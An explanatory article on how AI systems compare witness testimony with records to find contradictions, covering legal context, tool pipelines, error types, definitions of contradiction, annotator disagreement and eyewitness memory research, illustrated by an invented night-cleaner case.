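# Detecting inconsistency in testimony with AI without inventing contradictions

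## How AI systems compare testimony with records

Testimony is what a witness says happened, whether in court, in a police statement or in an official interview. Lawyers, police officers and immigration officials check it against records, meaning any documents or data relevant to the same events, such as the witness's earlier statements, other people's accounts, door logs, phone data and police notes. The work is slow, partly because conflicting passages may be hundreds of pages apart. Companies now sell software that does much of this work with large language models (LLMs), programs that can read text and answer questions about it.

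AI systems that compare testimony with records look for contradictions, which are pairs of statements that cannot both be true on any reasonable reading. They can miss a contradiction or report one that does not exist, and a false report may damage an honest witness's credibility.

### Who compares accounts, and why

Trial lawyers compare testimony with records to prepare for cross-examination. If a witness told the police one thing and tells the jury another, the opposing lawyer can confront her with the earlier statement, which American lawyers call impeachment. Hollenbeck (2026), in *Finding Prior Inconsistent Statements In Real Time*, an article for the transcription company Rev, describes the classic sequence. The lawyer commits the witness to her current version, establishes that she made the earlier statement, and then confronts her with the difference. The lawyer doesn't have to prove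 that she lied. Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence*, following a recent federal change, generally require that the witness have a chance to explain or deny the earlier statement before the other side introduces outside proof of it.

An amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence makes it more important in American federal courts whether two statements are inconsistent. Under the old rule, jurors could generally use an earlier inconsistent statement to doubt the witness, but not as proof of what happened. The exception, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) described as very narrow, covered only statements from trials and similar formal proceedings. In April the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) adopted the amendment, which removes that restriction from 1 December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners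 Must Take Note* explains that parties can then offer any prior inconsistent statement of a testifying witness as substantive evidence. A casual remark to a police officer may therefore become proof because it differs from what the witness said on the stand.

Police compare accounts to decide which leads to follow and what to ask next. In England and Wales, the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, tells interviewers to be prepared to believe an account, and to assess its accuracy by common sense and judgement rather than personal belief. American prosecutors also have a legal reason to compare accounts, because *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, requires them to share with the defence evidence that may show a defendant's innocence or cast doubt on a witness's truthfulness, as The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* notes. Axios'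 *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly 70% of investigators reported too little time to review all the digital data in their cases.

In asylum cases, the comparison can decide the outcome by itself. US law allows a judge to weigh the consistency between an applicant's written and oral statements, whether or not an inconsistency goes to the heart of the claim. One applicant, Serra, listed ten countries on his written application as his route to the United States, but later testified to "about 11 or 12". An immigration judge disbelieved him partly because of that discrepancy. The appeals board upheld the finding based only on this and one other inconsistency, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed it in 2023 for lack of substantial evidence. Applicants also have reasons to add information late. The British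 Home Office warns its interviewers that people may not disclose sensitive matters at interview and may tell an adviser or a clinician instead.

### The cleaner's six comparisons

In an invented example of what a tool has to judge, a night cleaner tells the police that she left work "about nine", saw a van, spoke to nobody and did not go back in. Three weeks later she adds that the van had a ladder and says she spoke to the guard on her way out. The building's door log shows her badge leaving at 21:14 and entering at 21:40. A police call note records that she left at eight. She calls the van white, and a colleague calls it grey.

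| | The cleaner's account | What it meets | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She left "about nine" | Badge leaves at 21:14 | Against a document |
| 2 | She left "about nine" | Call note: she left at eight | Against a document |
| 3 | She saw a van | Three weeks later: the van had a ladder | Same witness over time |
| 4 | She spoke to nobody | Three weeks later: she spoke to the guard | Same witness over time |
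| 5 | She did not go back in | Badge enters at 21:40 | Against a document |
| 6 | The van was white | Colleague: the van was grey | Between witnesses |

The last column follows the way iManage, which sells document software to law firms, divides its product. A hostile cross-examiner could put all six differences to her within a few minutes, and together they would sound bad. Whether any of them is a contradiction depends on what her words can reasonably mean and on what the log and the note recorded.

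### From transcript to flag

Most products work in roughly the same way. The legal software company Vaquill, for example, says its software extracts statements from each transcript, compares them across witnesses, verifies the result and writes it up.

The software first converts its sources to text by transcribing any audio and reading in the documents. Some of that text is someone else's write-up of what the witness said. In England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2023), the police usually prepare a full written statement for a significant witness from the recorded interview, which the witness then reviews and signs.

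Next, the system splits the text into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. The cleaner's first statement contains at least four claims: she left about nine, she saw a van, she spoke to nobody, and she did not go back in. A good split keeps the speaker, time and hedges with each claim. If the system drops "about", every later step uses a firmer claim than she made.

Mistakes in extraction are hard to recover from. *Time as Structure* (2026), a paper on extracting dates and events from legal documents, includes a test of a contradiction detector on pairs of documents with planted conflicts. On the examples used in development, the detector found all five conflicts and raised no false alarms. On a fresh set, scored blind, it found one of four in each of three runs. All the misses came from extraction, before the comparing step. The system never extracted one event, and it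 named another in Dutch in one run and in English in the next, so it did not link the two mentions. Nine planted conflicts are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

The system must then find which claims are related. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since *n* claims make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a file with 1,000 claims. *LegalWiz* (2025), a research framework that generates artificial legal documents and looks for contradictions in them, avoids the full comparison by using a fast filter to select only the likely pairs. Any such filter can miss a real conflict. For example, "I did not go back in" shares no words with a log line made up of a badge number, a door and a time, so a filter that looks for similar wording may never pair them.

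Only now does the system judge. For each surviving pair it asks, in effect, whether both passages can be true. One method is natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction, or neutral. Another is to put the question to an LLM directly. *LegalWiz* does both. Its LLM returns a yes-or-no label, a justification and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the framework weights the two verdicts by confidence:

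*w*(NLI) = *p*(NLI) / (*p*(NLI) + *p*(LLM))

and likewise for the LLM. Suppose the NLI model reports a contradiction with confidence 0.9 and the LLM reports none with confidence 0.6. The weights come to 0.6 and 0.4, and the NLI verdict counts for more. This is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy. If it does not, the formula favours whichever model is more sure of itself, right or wrong. *LegalWiz* then passes the candidate pairs to human annotators.

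AI models can contradict themselves when asked directly about the order of events. *Time as Structure* tested this separately, using pairs of questions that could not both have the same correct answer. One model that answered directly gave the same answer to both questions in 32% of pairs, and another did so in 52%. A method that first extracted the events and then derived their order never contradicted itself this way, but it answered far fewer of the pairs and did worse on the benchmark overall.

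The last step is to report any inconsistencies. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) defines the minimum output for a single document as a yes or no on whether it contains an inconsistency and, if yes, the set of sentences responsible. The sentences matter more to a lawyer, who can do little with a yes alone. Vaquill adds a check that drops any contradiction that cites a transcript outside the uploaded set or rests on testimony that the extraction step did not find. This should catch invented quotations, but it cannot catch cases where the system has misunderstood two genuine quotations, so someone has to read the testimony again. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), which presents a prototype for checking summaries of out-of-court testimony, points out that conflicting testimony and the need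 to consult other depositions or exhibits make this checking harder.

### The four outcomes

A flag is a system's report that two passages contradict each other. The system can be right or wrong both when it flags a pair and when it does not.

| | The passages contradict each other | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The system flags them** | Correct flag | False contradiction |
| **The system is silent** | Missed contradiction | Correct silence |

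A false contradiction first harms the witness, who may face a hostile cross-examination over nothing or no longer be believed by the police. It also harms anyone who depends on her testimony, such as a victim or a defendant with a true alibi. Serra's case shows how serious the harm can be, although a human judge, not an AI system, made the comparison.

A missed contradiction hurts the person the testimony is used against. A defendant may go to prison on an account that nobody challenged. If the prosecution's software misses a conflict in a prosecution witness's statements, the defence may never hear of it. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers made a similar point to The Record about evidence favourable to the defence in general, saying that with such tools prosecutors may withhold more of it, because the errors become much harder to detect.

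Correctly flagged inconsistencies can help either side. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) reports a Wisconsin sexual assault case in which defence lawyers noticed discrepancies in how the lead investigator discussed and documented his use of a body camera. They moved to dismiss the case in July 2023, using evidence that AI had helped to find. When a system correctly flags nothing, that outcome matters most to an honest witness, but it is seldom reported as a success because it leaves no trace.

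A false contradiction is also the easier of the two errors to catch, because it appears on a screen where a reader can check it. Longeye, an evidence-search tool for detectives, once marked a jail call as a confession when a suspect's priest was reading, in Spanish, a Bible passage about confessing sins. Its founder told Government Technology's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?* that the investigators listened to fifteen seconds of audio and moved on. In the same article, law professor Amy Kimpel wondered how many would move on from a less obvious error. Her doubt seems justified for contradictions, because to dismiss one, a reader has to look at both passages and think of a way they could both be true, and a lawyer who wants to discredit the witness has little reason to try.

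The table also assumes that someone can tell which column each pair belongs in. In *Dong v. Garland* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding against an asylum applicant in what the majority called a close case. Judge Tashima wrote in dissent that the supposed inconsistencies between the man's application and his testimony were not inconsistencies at all.

### Tools on offer

Lawyers have the widest choice of tools. Rev's software, according to Hollenbeck, searches transcripts, recordings and documents together and can point out contradictions without anyone asking for them. One trial lawyer describes running a surprise witness's every past statement through it and getting back a list of inconsistencies and a template for cross-examination. Hollenbeck counts a witness who "wasn't sure" before trial and is certain on the stand as having made a prior inconsistent statement, and says small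 shifts in detail can matter as much as outright contradictions. A tool that applied such a broad standard could flag the cleaner's ladder.

The ABA Journal lists several similar products for analysing depositions, including Depo IQ, which looks for contradictions and sentiment. ILTA, a legal technology association, describes a trial team that used software to find where three opposing experts had departed from their testimony in other cases. The software linked each current statement to the earlier testimony by page and line number and noted how they differed.

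Police use Closure and Longeye to search jail calls, interviews and case files, and JusticeText sells defence lawyers a tool for reviewing body camera footage. Axios reports that Anchorage approved a five-year, $375,000 contract for Closure. *Get Closure for Your Agency*, a page from the reseller Carahsoft, credits Closure with finding "critical evidence and contradictions" that helped to win a California prosecution, but it gives no count of the flags that investigators discarded. Longeye was in early use at 35 agencies in 2026, according to a Washington Post article that ran in The Indiana Lawyer as *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*. Longeye links every analysis to the original source, but most of the cases in which it was used had not yet reached a verdict.

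Some sellers say that their tools do not detect lies. VIDIZMO, which offers police software that searches recorded interviews for admissions and contradictions, distinguishes this search from having machines decide who is telling the truth. U.S. Legal Support's *AI Witness Analysis* also states that such tools "don't determine truthfulness", though the features it describes include flags for emotional reactions and micro-expressions.

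*Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Court Hearings and Cross-Examinations*, a project at Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, describes an LLM pipeline, still in development, for case files that can reach ten thousand pages. The pipeline is meant to find evidence that supports a witness's statement as well as evidence that conflicts with it, and to show the lawyer its reasoning. Looking for support has an advantage over searching for conflicts alone, because it may turn up a passage that reconciles two accounts. But the project also aims to detect deception, including deception by omission and paltering (misleading people with true statements), which is much more ambitious than finding two passages that cannot both be true.

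Published error rates are scarce. Stanford's project page reports no results, though the team plans to release a public dataset of labelled hearing excerpts, which would let outsiders measure tools of this kind. Hollenbeck gives no figure for Rev, and U.S. Legal Support gives none for its own inconsistency flags, even though it lists a known or potential error rate among the things American judges consider before they admit scientific evidence. The company does quote hallucination rates for general-purpose LLMs, which ranged from 1.8% to 6.4% among the top 25 in March 2026. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who has evaluated one of the police products, Truleo, told The Record that he was optimistic about the category but that "we need a lot more evidence". The available counts come from research prototypes like the detector in *Time as Structure*, which found one of four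 planted conflicts.

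## What counts as a contradiction

To work out an error rate for these tools, we must first decide which pairs of passages contradict each other. The basic definition from logic needs several additions before it works on what people tell the police.

### The logical definition

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true, though both may be false. If one witness says a car was red all over and another says it was blue all over, the car may have been green. A contradiction means that at least one statement is false, but it doesn't show which one or whether anyone lied.

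Two statements can be consistent even if one is true and the other is false. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave a 0 to the claims that evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the earth is flat, on the grounds that the evidence supports the first and refutes the second. The flat-earth claim is false, but it does not conflict with the claim about evolution. Huntsman and colleagues saw no such mistakes from ChatGPT 4.

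Most contradictions also depend on knowledge that appears in neither statement. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna", but "Mozart visited Salzburg" does not contradict "Mozart visited Vienna". The grammar is the same. As Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, explain, the difference is that a person has only one birthplace. They call such a relation functional. To find the contradiction, a system has to know that both sentences are about the same Mozart, that birth is functional, and that Salzburg and Vienna are separate places. ("Born in Salzburg" and "born in Austria" are both true.) In symbols, statements *T* and *H* contradict each other, given background knowledge *K*, when

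(*K* ∧ *T*) ⊨ ¬*H*

which means that if *K* and *T* are true, *H* must be false. If *K* is wrong, the contradiction may disappear.

With testimony, *K* has to cover the event and the time as well as the person. "The door was locked" and "the door was open" conflict only if they describe the same door at the same moment. Words must also have the same sense in both statements, since "he was fine" can mean that he was calm or that he was unhurt. *LegalWiz*, the framework that plants contradictions in artificial legal documents, defines contradictory statements as ones that cannot both be true "under the same interpretation". This definition doesn't settle which interpretation to use when a witness's words have several. For testimony, it is safer to count statements as contradictory only if they conflict under every reasonable reading, because otherwise a witness can lose her credibility over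 a meaning she never intended.

A reader's feeling that two statements clash is a poor substitute for this check. Feinmann, a researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that the standard logical definition, on which a contradiction is false in every possible world, does little to explain which sentences people find contradictory. If so, a passage can seem contradictory without containing a logical contradiction.

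### Natural language inference and the same-event problem

Computer scientists began studying contradiction as part of a broader question, whether one text follows from another. In the 2000s, a series of workshops called the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges asked systems to answer yes or no for pairs of texts. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) points out that "no" could mean either that the second text conflicted with the first or that it only went beyond it. The third challenge therefore included an optional task with three answers, which correspond to the three NLI labels. The neutral label is especially important for honest witnesses, because a statement such as "She saw a van" neither implies that the van had a ladder nor rules it out.

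De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning described an early contradiction detector in *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*. Under the definition they had proposed in 2008, which is looser than the logical one, two texts contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously". They divided contradictions into two groups. The first group is fairly easy to spot because it involves a negation, a pair of opposites, or numbers or dates that don't match. The second depends on sentence structure, shades of meaning or knowledge of the world. For example, one report described a man as the amir of a militant group and another called him a low-level militant. A reader has to know that an amir is a leader to see the conflict.

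Differing details are not a contradiction if the texts describe different events. A system that only compares death tolls will report a conflict between a text saying that more than 2,000 people died in the Johnstown Flood and one saying that 100 or more died in a ferry sinking. De Marneffe and colleagues added a filter that removed pairs of texts on different topics. The filter helped, but it could not tell apart two attacks on Iraqi army convoys that happened on different days in different places. They suggested considering how often such events happen. Attacks on convoys were common, so two reports naming different places were probably about two attacks. Princess Diana died only once, so a report placing her fatal crash in Paris must conflict with one placing it in London.

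Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had to settle how to handle this in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, for SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. Their example was a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, they will find hardly any contradictions except those involving sweeping universal claims. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event could be both.

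Bowman and colleagues avoided the problem by tying each pair to one photograph. Workers read its caption, without seeing the picture, and wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. If the original caption described two dogs running through a field, a definitely false one might say the pets were sitting on a couch. This setup makes it safe to assume that both captions describe the same event. That assumption is unsafe in a case file, where "the van" may be two vans and "when I left" may refer to two departures.

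### Differences that can both be true

Ritter and colleagues measured how often an apparent contradiction is a real one. From web pages they collected pairs of statements that gave the same subject two different values for a relation that seemed to allow only one, such as birthplace. They checked 8,844 pairs by hand, going back to the original pages when in doubt, and found 110 real contradictions, or 1.2%. Many of the others used two names for one thing (Mozart died of renal failure, or of kidney failure), or named a place and a larger place that contains it. Some were about two people with the same name, which caused about half of the false alarms the researchers examined from their own system. The share of real contradictions in a case file may be much higher, since its documents concern the same case.

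Apparent contradictions in testimony come in more varieties. The examples below are invented, apart from "pants" and "jeans".

| Kind of difference | Example | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | In March he mentions a knife and a bag, in June only the knife | He left out the bag |
| Added detail | In June he adds that the knife had a red handle | Nobody had asked him about the handle |
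| Approximation | "About fifty people"; the guest list has 47 names | "About fifty" includes 47 |
| Specificity | "Pants", later "jeans" | Jeans are pants |
| Different referent | Mr Khan was in the shop; Mr Khan was abroad | They are father and son |
| Different time | The gate was locked; the gate was open | Someone opened it in between |
| Different vantage point | The car came from the left; it came from the right | The witnesses stood on opposite sides of the road |
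| Reported speech | "My brother told me the bar was shut"; a receipt shows it was open | The brother did say so, but he was wrong |
| Translation | "In the afternoon"; "in the evening" | Two interpreters translated the Spanish word *tarde*, which covers both |
| Exception nearby | "I never drive at night"; a speeding ticket from 23:00 | Her next sentence was "except to collect my son" |

The most common differences between accounts are omissions and added details, which usually aren't contradictions. A forgotten detail appears in an earlier account but not a later one, and a reminiscent detail appears only in the later one. Stanley and Benjamin's *That's not what you said the first time* (2016) describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people watched a video of a mock crime and then gave two interviews. In the second interview, 98% of them added at least two details. *When does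 inconsistency matter*, a summary from CREST, a British centre for security research, puts both kinds of detail in separate categories from contradictory information. Such details may still be inaccurate. An omission can become a contradiction if the witness claimed to be giving a complete account. For example, if he said in March that the man carried a bag and in June that the man carried "a knife and nothing else", the two statements contradict each other.

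Stanley and Benjamin use the example of pants and jeans to show how hard it is to count details in an account. A witness who says "pants" and later "jeans" could be seen as repeating herself or as adding the fabric, but she hasn't contradicted herself either way. Yet *LegalWiz* includes specificity among its six types of contradiction, and describes it as one statement being more general or narrower than the other. Its example is a contradiction, because a policy that "applies globally" cannot apply "only to APAC" (the Asia-Pacific region), but the conflict comes from the word "only". A detector that followed the description literally would also flag the witness who said "pants" and then "jeans".

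When two numbers differ, the first thing to check is what each one measures. de Marneffe and colleagues' system reported a conflict between a 32% rise in Nike's profit and a 12% rise in its US orders. They also class as contradictory two reports of an explosion in Qana, one with "more than 50" civilians killed and the other with 78 confirmed dead. These reports may not conflict, since 78 is more than 50 and the second report may be later.

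Reported speech can hide a real conflict as well as create a false one. Another of their examples concerns Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead at Stockwell station in 2005. One news report said that eyewitnesses had described him in a padded jacket, while another said that leaked documents suggested a light denim one. Both reports can be accurate, because each only relays its source, but the eyewitnesses and the documents conflict. A useful flag would attribute each claim to its source, so that nobody blames a reporter, or a witness who repeats what she heard, for someone else's mistake.

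### A test, and the trouble with ingenuity

These cases suggest a test that starts by listing what each passage could reasonably mean, given the question that prompted it and the sentences around it. The pair is a contradiction only if no combination of those meanings makes both passages true.

The test is useless if it allows every conceivable story, because a clever enough reader could then reconcile any two accounts. The reader could suppose that the suspect has an identical twin, or that two vans had the same number plate.

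The answer is to weight the readings by how plausible they are. Give each combination of readings *r* a probability *p*(*r*), so that the probabilities add up to 1, and add up those on which both passages can be true:

*P*(reconcilable) = Σ *p*(*r*), over every *r* on which both can be true

Two statements count as a contradiction if the total probability of the readings on which both are true falls below a small threshold, say 5%. The possibility that a suspect has an identical twin adds almost nothing to this total, unless the suspect is known to have one. The figures will be rough, but estimating them requires people to say how likely they think each reading is, so that others can dispute it.

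The RTE challenges used what Voorhees calls an "ordinary understanding" principle, under which two texts contradict each other if a human reader would most likely conclude that they could not both be true. That sets the threshold at roughly 50%. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), a study of the reasons annotators give for their labels, includes a pair of texts that gave different phone numbers for one man. All six annotators listed for it chose contradiction. One conceded that the man could have several numbers, but thought it more likely that he had only one, because it was connected to his business. That reasoning satisfies the RTE rule, but under a stricter rule the pair is not a contradiction, because plenty of people have two phone numbers. Testimony needs the stricter rule, though the looser one may be enough for searching news articles, where a false flag wastes a minute.

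A strict threshold for contradictions still limits how much a dishonest witness can explain away. Suppose her account contains five differences, and each can be reconciled only by a reading with a probability of 30%. None of them is a contradiction, but if the readings are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. An investigator may reasonably doubt the account as a whole because of the five differences together, rather than any single pair of statements. If each reading had a probability of 95%, the chance that all five hold would be 77%.

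### Verdicts on the cleaner

The first and third of the cleaner's six comparisons are easy to judge, and neither is a contradiction. "About nine" is consistent with 21:14, and the ladder is a reminiscent detail, meaning one she mentioned only in a later account. The first would be a contradiction if she had said "nine exactly", and the third if she had said that the van had nothing on its roof.

The sixth comparison is an apparent contradiction, because she described a white van and her colleague described a grey one. CREST uses a change in the colour of a piece of clothing as its example of contradictory information, and a coat described first as red and then as blue would probably qualify. But white and grey are close, and dirt or street lighting could make one look like the other. She and her colleague may also have stood in different places or seen different vans.

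Her statement that she did not go back in looks worse for her, because the door log shows that her badge was used to enter at 21:40. But the log records badges rather than people, so the two conflict only given the background knowledge (*K* in the formula) that nobody else was using her badge. She may have lent it to a colleague or dropped it by the door. Until someone checks, this too is an apparent contradiction, though an investigator should certainly ask her about it.

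The fourth comparison, between "nobody" and the guard she later mentioned, depends on what the officer asked, which the example leaves out. If he asked whether she spoke to anyone near the van, "nobody" meant nobody in the street, and both statements can be true. If he asked whether she spoke to anyone at all that evening, they contradict each other, unless she thought a "good night" too trivial to count. The right verdict is that the evidence doesn't settle it, and the next step is to find the interview transcript.

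The last comparison is with the call note, which gives her departure time as eight. That is too early to match the "about nine" in her statement, and the door log shows only one exit, at 21:14, so the two times can't refer to separate departures. The note and her statement therefore contradict each other. This is the only contradiction among the six comparisons, and it does not establish that she changed her story, because someone else wrote the note and may have misheard her.

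### The wider legal notion

American trial lawyers can use several of these differences against her anyway. Stanley and Benjamin describe "impeachment by omission", in which a lawyer discredits a witness with a detail she left out of her earlier account. If the lawyer asks whether she mentioned the ladder to the police and she says no, the jury may conclude that she made it up. Hollenbeck's witness who "wasn't sure" before trial and is certain on the stand is a similar case, since each statement can be true of the day she made it.

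The legal notion is wider because a cross-examiner wants to know whether a difference gives the jury a reason to doubt the witness. A tool for trial lawyers may therefore reasonably list the ladder, as long as the tool labels it an added detail. Calling it a contradiction would wrongly imply that one of the witness's accounts must be false.

Decision-makers can also confuse the two notions. Serra, an asylum applicant, listed ten countries and later said "about 11 or 12". Both statements can be true, because a list can leave out a country or two and "about" makes the later figure an estimate, but the immigration judge counted the difference against him.

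### Pairs that divide readers

Careful people often disagree about whether two texts conflict. For the RTE task that Voorhees analysed, two experienced assessors independently labelled each of 800 pairs and agreed on 83%. They agreed less on contradictions, with both seeing one in only 66 of the 120 pairs where at least one of them did. Some of these disagreements were slips, and others were what Voorhees calls legitimate differences of opinion, for example over whether Hollywood is the same as Los Angeles.

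Annotators agree more when the material is simple. Bowman and colleagues had five people label each pair in part of SNLI. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs, and agreement was higher for contradictions than for neutral pairs. Annotators agreed 96% of the time about the conflicts that *LegalWiz* planted within single documents, but the instructions for writing those conflicts ruled out hedging words such as "may" and "sometimes", which witnesses often use.

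Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether annotators disagree only because of carelessness. They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If carelessness were the only cause, the ratings for each pair should cluster around a single value, and enough annotators would reveal it. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and where the statistical model used more than one cluster, it generally predicted held-back ratings better. For pairs with a second cluster, an average would describe an opinion that few raters held.

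In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, then sentences, then a whole paragraph, and disagreement increased as the context grew. They call this exploratory, partly because longer texts are harder work and tired readers give more scattered answers. The cleaner's interview transcript is still worth finding, since the officer's question could settle what "nobody" meant. But a longer extract by itself may only give readers more to interpret differently.

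Some of the variation comes from the text and some from the people reading it. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, identified ten sources of disagreement, including uncertain sentence meaning, annotators' biases and quirks of the task. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) lists tolerance for vagueness among the differences between readers, which could determine whether a reader accepts half past nine as "about nine". Readers' habits can also be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiles one annotator who defaults to neutral whenever the meaning is ambiguous and another who strongly favours contradiction in some circumstances. Whether a system flags a witness's statements as contradictory could depend on which of them labelled its training examples.

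*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes treating such disagreement as a sign that several readings coexist. Voorhees had suggested a practical version in 2008, making "unknown" the correct answer for every pair that divides the annotators. This is a sensible default for contradictions in testimony, because if a careful reader can see how both passages could be true, there is probably a reasonable reading that reconciles them. But agreement among annotators does not rule out such a reading. In the example of the two phone numbers, six people can agree on a contradiction even though the man may have had a second phone.

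## What an inconsistency says about a witness's accuracy

Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, give the example of a witness at a crime scene who tells the police that the culprit was slim and brown-haired and wore jeans. Several weeks later he gives much the same description, but now says the man was blond and wore a black cardigan. The example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Are the details that changed wrong? And should the police now put less trust in the rest of what he said, including the jeans?

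Police officers, lawyers and mock jurors see inconsistent statements as a sign of overall inaccuracy, according to research that Krix and colleagues cite, and American judges tell jurors to look out for inconsistencies. In *How good are future lawyers in judging the accuracy of reminiscent details?*, the psychologist Aileen Oeberst (2015) points out that some of these instructions use "inconsistency" so broadly that it covers forgotten and reminiscent details as well as contradictions.

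### Why honest accounts vary

What people remember depends partly on retrieval cues, such as a question, a place or a mood, that help bring a memory to mind. In 2009 the psychologists Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell used this idea to explain why witnesses add details later. If the second interview supplies a cue that the first one lacked, the witness can reach a memory that she had all along. A witness may also forget a detail because she has lost the cue, even though she still has the memory.

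Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, tested this explanation by changing the cues. They showed 168 psychology students a three-minute film of a robbery and had them write down what they remembered twice, 48 hours apart. Some students simply described the robbery. Others told it in order or backwards, or from the viewpoint of the robber or the police officer. As expected, students whose cues changed between sessions added more new details than those who used the same cues twice. According to Stanley and Benjamin, the average student repeated 20.4 details, dropped 9.2 and added 8.4, so more than a quarter of the second account was new.

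Witnesses also choose what to report. Someone with a faint memory of a ladder may leave it out of one interview and mention it in the next because she has become more willing to report things she is unsure of. Stanley and Benjamin list other possible causes, including the extra time a second attempt gives people to search their memories. A more worrying possibility is that the witness learned the detail from another witness or a news report.

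Memories of routine events are harder to tell apart. *Repeated recall of repeated events accuracy and consistency* re-analyzes five studies in which people described one of several similar experiences. They often assigned details to the wrong occasion and often changed parts of their reports from one interview to the next. The night cleaner leaves the same building after every shift, so she could easily place a chat with the guard on the wrong night.

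### How accurate the changed details are

To find out whether a changed detail is wrong, researchers need to know what happened, so they usually show people a film. Krix and colleagues showed 84 German police students a film of just over two minutes, in which a man distracts a woman by asking for directions while his accomplice steals her wallet. About half an hour later, some of the students wrote down everything they could remember. The others completed a Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that asks witnesses to imagine themselves back at the scene, describe people and events section by section, and draw a sketch. A week later, all 84 filled in the booklet.

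The researchers compared both statements with the film, using a list of 685 possible details, where "The thief sat at the rightmost table" counted as four. Consistent details were right 92% of the time, forgotten and reminiscent details 86%, and contradictory details 40%. A reminiscent detail was therefore wrong about one time in seven, compared with about one in twelve for a repeated detail.

Contradictions were rare, making up 3.4% of the second statement, or about four details out of 120. Reminiscent details, meaning those missing from the first statement, made up 27%, and every student added some. Their share was 36% when the first interview was free recall, but only 19% when it used the booklet. A likely reason is that the booklet had drawn out more the first time and left less to add.

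A thorough first interview can also produce more omissions. Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, had people describe a scavenger hunt twice, a week apart, and told them to make up part of the account. Follow-up questions led to fuller first statements and then to more omissions in the second. The number of differences between two statements therefore depends partly on how the police asked their questions.

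The 40% accuracy figure for contradictory details covers only the later version of each detail, because Krix and colleagues didn't score the earlier one. A witness who always corrected an earlier mistake would score 100% on this measure, so the 50% ceiling they give for it applies instead to the average of the two versions. In Gilbert and Fisher's experiment, that average was 49% (also reported by Dianiska and Meissner), which implies that one of the two versions was true in almost every contradictory pair. An investigator who finds a contradiction has good reason to ask the witness about it, as CREST suggests, because there may be a plausible explanation for the change.

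Other experiments give a similar ranking, though with lower figures for details that appeared only once. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, showed 80 people a film of a man stalking a woman. Trained interviewers then questioned each viewer twice using the Cognitive Interview, in which witnesses mentally return to the scene and report everything without guessing. The second interview brought out about 15 new correct details and 6 new errors per person, and contradictions were extremely rare.

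Oeberst replaced the film with a live event. Shortly before a law class, a young man walked in, switched the projector on and off, unplugged it, coiled the cord, and took the machine away or tried to. Afterwards, 27 of the students wrote down what they had seen, and did so again a week later. A hidden camera had recorded the incident, so Oeberst could check their answers. The answers contained only five contradictions, too few to analyse.

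Scoring accounts of events takes judgement, for example when a witness says "pants" and then "jeans". Stanley and Benjamin avoided this problem by using lists of objects. In their first experiment, 77 students looked at 60 simple drawings. In the second, 150 students spent five minutes with 40 objects on a table. The students then took two or three tests, with a computer game in between, and in each test they typed the names of as many objects as they could.

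| Study | What people saw | Consistent | Forgotten | Reminiscent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Fisher | Film of a robbery | 95% | 93% | 87% | 49% |
| Krix and colleagues | Film of a theft | 92% | 86% | 86% | 40% |
| Oeberst | Live theft of a projector | 92% | 79% | 71% | Too few |
| Odinot and colleagues | Film of a stalker | 88% | About 70% | About 70% | Too few |
| Stanley and Benjamin | Drawings | 91% | 73% | 72% | Does not apply |
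| Stanley and Benjamin | Objects on a table | 87% | 63% | 69% | Does not apply |

The percentages show the share of reported details that were correct. In every row, details that people gave both times were the most accurate. A memory that comes back under different cues is probably strong.

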